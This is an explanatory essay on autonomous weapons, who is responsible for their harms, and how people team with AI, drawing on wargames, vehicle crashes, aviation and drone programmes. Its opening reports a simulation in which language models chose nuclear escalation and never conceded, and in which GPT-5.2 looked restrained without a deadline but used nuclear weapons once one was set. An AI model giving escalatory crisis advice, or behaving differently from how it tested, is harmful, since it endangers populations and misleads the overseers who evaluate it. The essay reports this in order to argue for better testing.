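| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

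Full nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost every match against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. Its median peak on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. A government that had tested the model only in open-ended crises might have thought it too cautious to be dangerous, and then asked for its advice in a crisis with a deadline.

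There are good reasons not to treat these percentages as forecasts. Payne accepts that twenty-one games are too few to support firm statistical conclusions. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Developers have since replaced the models used in the games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

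The rules may also have encouraged escalation. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a side won by gaining enough of it. A model could therefore win by using nuclear weapons, while a concession usually brought it closer to losing. Real leaders would also have to consider the danger to their own cities. No humans played the same game, so the results can't show how much of the behaviour came from the models rather than the scoring. However, Payne cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

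A tired leader with ten minutes to make a nuclear decision might get confident advice from a language model to escalate. This danger is more realistic than a model making the decision itself, which Payne notes nobody proposes. The simulation is a good reason to test models under deadlines, and against human experts in the same game, before any government relies on their advice.

### When speed protects people

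Missile defence is the clearest case for letting machines act without waiting for approval. If a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, travelling at 800 metres a second, the missile will hit the ship in about 31 seconds. The crew might approve one shot in that time, but they could not properly assess ten missiles arriving from different directions.

Hawley criticizes Patriot but thinks intercepting ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for people to control each step. The system's record in 2003 supports his view. According to the Defense Science Board, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Requiring a person to study and approve every shot could have led to deaths.

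An army could try to get the benefit of speed without the danger by allowing automatic fire only against missiles and requiring approval for anything that might be an aircraft, but this rule depends on the computer classifying objects correctly. Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, so the rule would have allowed automatic fire at it. The rule would be safer if commanders also kept friendly aircraft out of the area and switched on automatic mode only when an attack was likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it went further and advised against using automatic mode.

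Uncrewed weapons may also slow a crisis down, because a country can lose one without anyone dying. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it much harder to hold back if Iran had killed an American crew.

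Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, found the same pattern in wargames with national security professionals, who tended to respond less aggressively to the loss of a drone than to that of a crewed aircraft. But governments may also send drones on missions they would consider too risky for a pilot. Confrontations might then become more frequent, with each loss less dangerous.

This restraint comes from having nobody on board, so it applies equally to remote-controlled and autonomous drones. It also applies only to the side that loses the drone. If an autonomous drone misreads a situation and kills the crew of a patrol boat, the other government has to respond to those deaths, and learning that nobody ordered the attack may not calm it.

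## Who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm?

If an autonomous drone kills the crew of a patrol boat that nobody meant to attack, their families will want to know who is responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible for what some autonomous weapons do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The researcher Madeleine Elish worries instead that people will blame whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person barely controlled it.

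### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not misidentified them. It knows they are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is hard to say whom to charge here. The argument runs roughly as follows:

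1. People can fight a war justly only if someone is fairly responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they were careful, because the machine learns and makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
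5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. If nobody answers for killing enemy soldiers, we treat them "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who decided to kill them or why. A practical reason is that courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't blame for what their grown-up children do. He argues that punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that we cared about. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be no better than sending a human soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and considers Sparrow's version the most fully developed.

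Sparrow's argument concerns machines that learn from experience and have something like goals of their own, so it covers fewer weapons than it may seem to. He accepts that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough that their commanders would be responsible too. The radar-hunting Harpy therefore creates no responsibility gap. A drone whose image-recognition software stays fixed after testing is somewhere in between, but probably closer to the Harpy.

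### Replies to Sparrow

The first premise allows for accidents. Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for a death in war, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical. If a weapon behaved as its users expected in 999 of 1,000 attacks, they would be responsible for those 999, and the other might count as an accident. The argument would then depend on how often a weapon does something nobody could have expected, which tests can partly measure.

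*The Start Button Problem* (2025) challenges the third premise by arguing that we can blame the commander for the weapon's errors, because the commander chose to activate it and could foresee that an autonomous machine might make errors. This works well for reckless commanders. Someone who releases a poorly tested drone over a market deserves blame even if they didn't know which shopper it would kill. The argument is weaker when a careful commander sends a well-tested drone over an empty minefield and it unexpectedly hunts down soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming that commander for a massacre seems unfair, because the risk they took was small and reasonable.

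*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them is incoherent. Sparrow's best answer is his comparison with child soldiers, who make real choices that their officers don't fully control, but whom we don't hold fully responsible.

The comparison also helps his critics. Recruiting children under 15 is a war crime in itself, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of it in 2012. Prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled each killing by a child. Governments could similarly make it a crime to deploy a weapon that nobody understands well enough to predict.

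Under international law, a state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, including how they use weapons, and a victim's government doesn't have to prove that any individual was guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The settlement gave the families only part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed, because no individual accepted responsibility for the deaths. It also took eight years and required the American government's consent.

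Finally, an army can decide who is responsible before it launches the weapon. The standing instructions that Devitt proposes would legally link commanders to an autonomous system's actions, even when the commanders are far away or out of contact. But this assignment can still be unfair, because an officer who is ordered to sign for a weapon without understanding it accepts responsibility without having control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would rule this out, because it requires the responsible person to understand what the system can do.

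### Why war crimes are hard to prove

A court may not be able to convict a commander who is morally to blame. The ICC's founding treaty generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events", and ICC judges have generally read this as excluding recklessness. Some other tribunals have convicted people for reckless attacks on civilians, but carelessness alone is not usually enough.

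Suppose tests show that an autonomous weapon hits civilians in one strike out of 200. A commander who orders one strike doesn't know it will kill civilians, since there is a 99.5% chance that it won't. If the commander orders 500 strikes, the chance that at least one will hit civilians is about 92%, provided the errors are independent. The commander then knows that somebody will probably die by mistake, but still doesn't intend the death or know which strike will cause it. Generals who order long artillery campaigns are in the same position, and the law doesn't treat them as criminals if they take proper precautions.

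Command responsibility doesn't easily solve the problem of who is responsible. Under this doctrine, a commander is guilty if subordinates commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one because it has no criminal intent. A commander could be guilty if an officer deliberately misused an autonomous weapon, but not if the officer used it carefully and it did harm by bad luck.

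One remedy is to rely less on criminal law. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should be liable to pay for serious violations, which she called "war torts", even if nobody had committed a crime. This would give governments a financial reason to buy safer weapons, but they would have to agree to it first.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people who operate complex automated systems can end up taking the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

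One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But their control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put off fixing a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it mainly on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made errors, but she objects to treating these as the whole explanation.

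Her worry is closely related to Sparrow's. If people feel that someone must answer for a death, but nobody is clearly responsible, they may blame the nearest person. Sparrow thought that armies would blame the commanding officer, and that this might be unjust.

### Uber's fatal crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

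| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
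| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would slow down gently and rely on the driver to intervene. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's own emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the speed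 at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. It gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

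Uber had reason to expect this sort of distraction. In less than a year it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, although it checked in-car videos only occasionally. In autumn 2017 it nevertheless cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

Only Vasquez, the backup driver, was prosecuted. In March 2019 a county prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her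 lawyer told the judge that a crash was inevitable with only one person in each car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only".

MIT Technology Review treats the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone, since the headlines blamed Uber at first but moved on from the company within days. The crash fits the idea less well than Three Mile Island does, because Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, whereas the plant's operators were working from misleading information. But Uber decided how the car would brake, how many people would be in it, and how closely to supervise them, and those decisions affected every test drive. Vasquez's guilt does not excuse the company, because both can be responsible for the same death.

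### The verdict against Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

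In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). That made Tesla liable for about $43 million of the roughly $129 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

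The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla's appeal, as does the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group. The foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury mainly blamed the driver.

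Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That would reduce them to about $128 million. The states say excessive damages discourage useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The argument that the driver was more at fault isn't very convincing by itself, because a company can deserve punishment even if someone else contributed more to a particular crash. Whether Tesla deserves it depends on how it designed and marketed Autopilot, and the appeal court may still decide that the award was too high.

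The plaintiffs also had trouble getting the evidence. Tesla told them that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Without the data, the jury would have had to divide the blame knowing less about what the car did.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash, instead of leaving it to a jury. The government must first authorise a vehicle as self-driving, under safety principles that aim for it to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself.

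A person who sits in the car and can take over is the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge this person for the way the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. The user must still be fit to drive, and must take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time. Once that time is up, they are responsible like any other driver. If nobody in the car is expected to take over, a licensed company must oversee the journey.

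If an authorised car drives dangerously and kills someone, regulators can fine the company, order it to make changes, or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not automatically face the criminal charges a driver would. The company and its managers can be charged if they hide or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

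In Sparrow's terms, Parliament has accepted that sometimes no individual will be guilty of a death on the road. It has tried to make this tolerable by making a company answer for the car and ensuring victims are compensated. This seems fairer than prosecuting a passenger who was allowed to look away from the road.

If the Act had applied in the American cases, McGee would still have been the driver because Autopilot needs constant supervision, although the Act restricts marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it doesn't. Vasquez would probably have had no immunity either, because nobody had authorised the test car she was in as self-driving. The government said in 2025 that it planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so its rules for dividing responsibility are still largely untested.

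### A similar scheme for weapons

An army could copy the basic idea. A named senior officer would certify each type of weapon and state the conditions in which it works. The commander who launched it would be responsible for staying within those conditions, and the state would pay for unlawful harm without making victims prove who was at fault. Operators would be immune if they followed the rules and had no realistic chance to intervene, but not if they ignored a clear warning. This immunity would have protected a crew like the one that shot down the Tornado, who had about a minute to act and saw the wrong symbol on their screen.

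The main difficulty is that the state would be regulating itself. British regulators can punish a car company because they are independent of it, and a victim can go to court. People harmed by a foreign army usually have neither an independent regulator nor a court to turn to. American law bars most claims against the government over combat, and often protects manufacturers that built what the government specified.

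The scheme would also need good records. Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash because the car stored each classification and a camera recorded the driver's eyes. A weapon would need to record at least:

- the version of its software and target profile, and the area and time limits someone set
- what its sensors detected and how it classified each object, including any changes
- what its operators saw, and when they approved or tried to stop an attack
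- who certified the weapon and who ordered its use

A drone that explodes on impact destroys its own records, and jamming may prevent it from sending them. The army can still keep the settings and approvals from before launch, and the drone could transmit a short summary whenever it has a link. The army could also immediately give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each record, which would reveal no secrets but would show whether anyone had later changed the record.

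Someone outside the chain of command would then have to investigate. The NTSB looks for causes and doesn't assign blame, and the British Act creates inspectors who work similarly. Witnesses can be more willing to talk to investigators who don't assign blame, but prosecutors must still be able to open their own case. The investigators would need access to the classified records and a deadline for telling the families and the public what happened. Otherwise the army could hold the findings back, as the Pentagon has done with its report on the Minab strike.

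A democratic government could do all this for its own forces without waiting for a treaty. It would be much harder to get a government to investigate itself if it was losing a war or had meant to kill the civilians.

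## Can people and autonomous agents work as a team?

Naming a responsible officer before a mission doesn't help much if the officer and the machine misinterpret each other's actions during the mission. A supervisor mainly needs to see what a machine is doing and be able to stop it. Teammates also need to predict each other's actions and adjust to them, because each relies on the other's work.

Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who design robots, wrote in 2014 that teamwork between people and autonomous agents requires each side to be able to observe the other's state and goals, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. For example, a driver needs to know that a car is about to hand back control, and the car needs some way to detect whether the driver is awake.

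### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when these conditions aren't met. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if an external sensor showed it pointing too high. Boeing didn't describe MCAS in the pilots' manual, and most crews didn't know it existed.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 wrongly showed the nose far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it with a switch on the control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made weaker corrections, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

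The pilots couldn't see that MCAS was active or predict that it would keep reactivating, but they had two switches that could stop it by cutting power to the motor it used. Another crew had flipped those switches on the same aircraft the day before, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and had landed safely without knowing what the problem was.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. US guidelines allowed four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

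Telling pilots about the fault wasn't enough either. Boeing had already told airlines how to stop MCAS when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing has since redesigned the software to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never to push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back.

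MCAS was a simple automatic function with no artificial intelligence. More capable software could explain itself better, but it can also do many more things that a crew wouldn't expect.

### Calibrated trust

A pilot who knows what a machine does still has to decide when to rely on it. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives the standard account of this decision. It defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and could come to harm. Trust is calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little ignore it where it would help.

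Lee and See add that trust should be specific. A pilot may be right to trust a drone to hold formation but not to identify other aircraft, or to trust it in clear weather but not in cloud. A single score for "trust in the drone" would hide these differences.

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, most often with a 12-item scale from 2000. Questionnaires are quick, but people can be wrong about how much a machine helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be wary of relying on what users report.

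It is more informative to compare when people rely on a machine with when the machine is right. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and two operators each accept 95. One accepts all 90 right ones and five wrong ones. The other accepts 86 right ones and nine wrong ones. They rely on the system equally often and might give the same answers on a questionnaire, but only the first is good at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

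An operator who accepts 90% of the advice from a machine that is right 90% of the time isn't necessarily calibrated. Suppose the operator is right 70% of the time alone, can't tell which recommendations are wrong, and rejects one in ten at random. The operator will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88% of cases, less than the 90% they would get by accepting everything. Rejecting advice helps only if the operator has some information about when the machine fails. This reasoning assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, but an officer may reasonably reject many correct targets to avoid striking one school.

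Machines also need to rely on people to the right degree. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American self-driving companies, found that all seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The senator's office doubts this because the Waymo car in Austin followed a remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus. The car had camera images of the stop arms but gave the worker's answer too much weight.

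### When a team beats its best member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, is the best baseline for how people and AI perform together. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, the combination did worse on average than whichever partner did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. MIT Sloan quotes Malone as saying that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

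Combinations of people and AI did beat people working alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations. A hospital that only compared its doctors with and without AI could therefore see a clear improvement and miss that the AI would have done better alone.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced it by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

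Combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing, where they gained a little on average. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, so chance could explain the gain. In most of the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice. Very few divided the work in advance so that each partner did what it was best at.

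Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's language models. Newer experiments suggest that better AI doesn't automatically make a better team. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people without them. Those using the models often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the several that a model offered.

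Results are better for creative work in companies. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, and one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The experiment didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show whether the people working with AI added anything.

Medicine also provides the clearest evidence that people and autonomous agents can work as a team. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind, because people and models make different mistakes. For example, if three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right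 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they all make the same mistakes.

The researchers combined answers that people and models had given separately, so nobody in these mixed groups had to decide whether to trust a machine. Targeting staff could use this method when they have hours to assess a site, but a pilot with seconds to react could not.

As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person lowered the average score on tasks of that kind. With weapons, though, a person who slightly lowers the overall accuracy of a target list may still be worth having if they catch the few mistakes that would kill the most people.

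### Agents that learn with copies of themselves

The teams in these experiments mostly exchanged advice. When a person and a machine act at the same time, they also need shared conventions, like driving on the same side of the road. Machines that learn by practising with copies of themselves often develop conventions that nobody else knows.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020) illustrated the problem with a game in which two players must choose the same lever without talking. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two copies of an agent that have practised together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But if each player picks one of the nine at random, as two strangers might, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Strangers do much better to pick the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but an agent that practises with copies of itself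 learns to avoid it.

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) tested how well autonomous agents work with people in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The cooks have to put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it without getting in each other's way. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with people, who took different routes and divided the work differently. Agents trained with a model built from recordings of human players did better with people.

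Later methods reduced the need for recordings. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent with many different partners, including unskilled ones saved from early in their own training. People scored more with this agent than with one trained on copies of itself, and preferred playing with it. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents with a single partner across an enormous number of kitchen layouts. An agent can't memorise a routine for every kitchen, so it has to learn habits that work generally, such as keeping out of the way. These agents also played better with people than agents trained by competing methods.

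These methods have closed much of the gap in *Overcooked*, but with two cooks and a handful of actions, the players have few ways to misunderstand each other. Teammates in air combat have far more, and a real wingman can't practise in a billion versions of a war.

Language-model agents have an advantage because they have learned many human conventions from text and can explain their plans in words. Haochen Sun and colleagues (2025) found in a harder version of the game that language models were good at understanding the goal but much weaker at offering help and adapting. Coding agents had similar trouble working with each other. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of agents related changes to make to the same software. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that did both jobs, even though they could message each other. Much stronger models have appeared since and may do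 better, but testing an agent alone won't show whether it can work well with others.

### Fan-out

A person who works with several machines has to divide their attention between them. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can handle effectively. Human-robot interaction researchers estimate it from how long a machine can be left alone and how long a person needs to attend to it.

Suppose each drone needs 15 seconds of attention and can then fly safely for 120 seconds without any. After attending to one drone, the operator has time for 120 ÷ 15 = 8 others before the first needs attention again:

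*fan-out = time left alone ÷ time to attend + 1 = 120 ÷ 15 + 1 = 9*

Nine is a maximum, because the operator would be busy every second and no two drones could need attention at once. Operators also need time to remember what each drone was doing. If that adds ten seconds, each drone needs 25 seconds of attention and the fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 25 + 1, or about 5.8, so the operator can handle five drones. A fighter pilot also has to fly an aircraft. Even without the extra ten seconds, a pilot who could spare only a fifth of their attention would have a fan-out of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, enough for one drone.

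### Robotaxis and drone swarms

The best current figures for civilian fan-out come from robotaxis. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, although not every car is on the road at once.

These staff answer questions and can suggest a route, but they don't drive the cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but that this had never happened outside training.

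All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often staff step in, but Waymo's own figures limit how much time its staff can spend helping the cars. With 70 people on duty around the clock, staff work 11,760 hours a week, while the cars provide more than 400,000 rides. Staff can therefore spend at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average, and probably much less because they also wait for requests. That could mean one long problem in every 20 rides or a quick question in every ride, so the average alone doesn't show how much the cars depend on people.

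Network delay is another concern. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its overseas staff, who make up half the workforce. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. When a stopped car needs guidance, the several seconds a person takes to understand the scene are probably a bigger problem than a quarter-second network delay.

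The fan-out formula also assumes that machines need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked staff to confirm. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up and some cars blocked traffic. A ratio of machines to staff that works on an ordinary day can fail when one event affects the whole fleet. In war, an enemy could cause this deliberately with jamming or a new kind of decoy.

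Published ratios of people to drones vary widely. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described three-person Ukrainian teams using software from the company Swarmer, usually with three drones and at most eight. In 2021 exercises by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person directed more than 100 drones and ground robots. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones.

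| | Machines per person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Swarmer's software in Ukraine, 2025 | 1 to 3 | Plans the attack, chooses targets and flies the mission with two colleagues |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Answers questions from cars that can stop and wait |
| DARPA exercise, 2021 | More than 100 | Gives tasks to groups of robots, while other staff handle launches and safety |

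The Ukrainian ratio is the lowest mainly because these teams carry out real attacks. Telling 100 drones to search a row of buildings takes little attention. But if all 100 were armed and each found a target within the same ten minutes, one person would need 50 minutes to approve the strikes at 30 seconds each. An army that wants a person to judge every attack can therefore still use large swarms, but it can't have one person control one that attacks quickly.

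### The X-62A and uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force has gone furthest in testing AI as a partner for fighter pilots. Its X-62A is a modified F-16 that software can fly while safety pilots sit on board. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Air Force Research Laboratory) presents the X-62A's 2023 dogfight as the first between an AI and a human pilot in real aircraft. The Air Force didn't disclose who won (Kaye, *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*).

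Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, but the AI used live data in the 2026 tests, which made them closer to real combat. In April it flew the X-62A in 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights, guided by an infrared sensor, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes parallel tests that installed an agent from another supplier and tried out rules to stop it from exceeding limits set by its users. These rules matter more for teamwork than the intercepts do, because a pilot can plan around an aircraft that reliably stays inside known limits.

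The aircraft meant to work with pilots are the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. The programme moved quickly in 2026:

- In a test reported in February, an F-22 pilot directed an older uncrewed jet, the MQ-20, to change course, fly patrols and carry out simulated attacks, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).
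- In July the U.S. Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired a missile at a digital target, with people keeping oversight of the weapon's release.
- In October an F-22 pilot controlled one of Anduril's aircraft from the cockpit for the first time, as Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, reported.
- In November several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.
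- On 3 December the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Nevada for their first large exercise, Emerald Flag in Florida.

*USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that an officer in the unit preparing the aircraft for service expects exercises like Emerald Flag to build "intangibles like trust in the CCA". *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, expects simulations to be important for building trust. But if the simulated wingmen almost never fail, pilots will learn to rely on them too much. The simulations should include lost links, wrong identifications and wingmen that misunderstand an order, as often as testing suggests these will happen.

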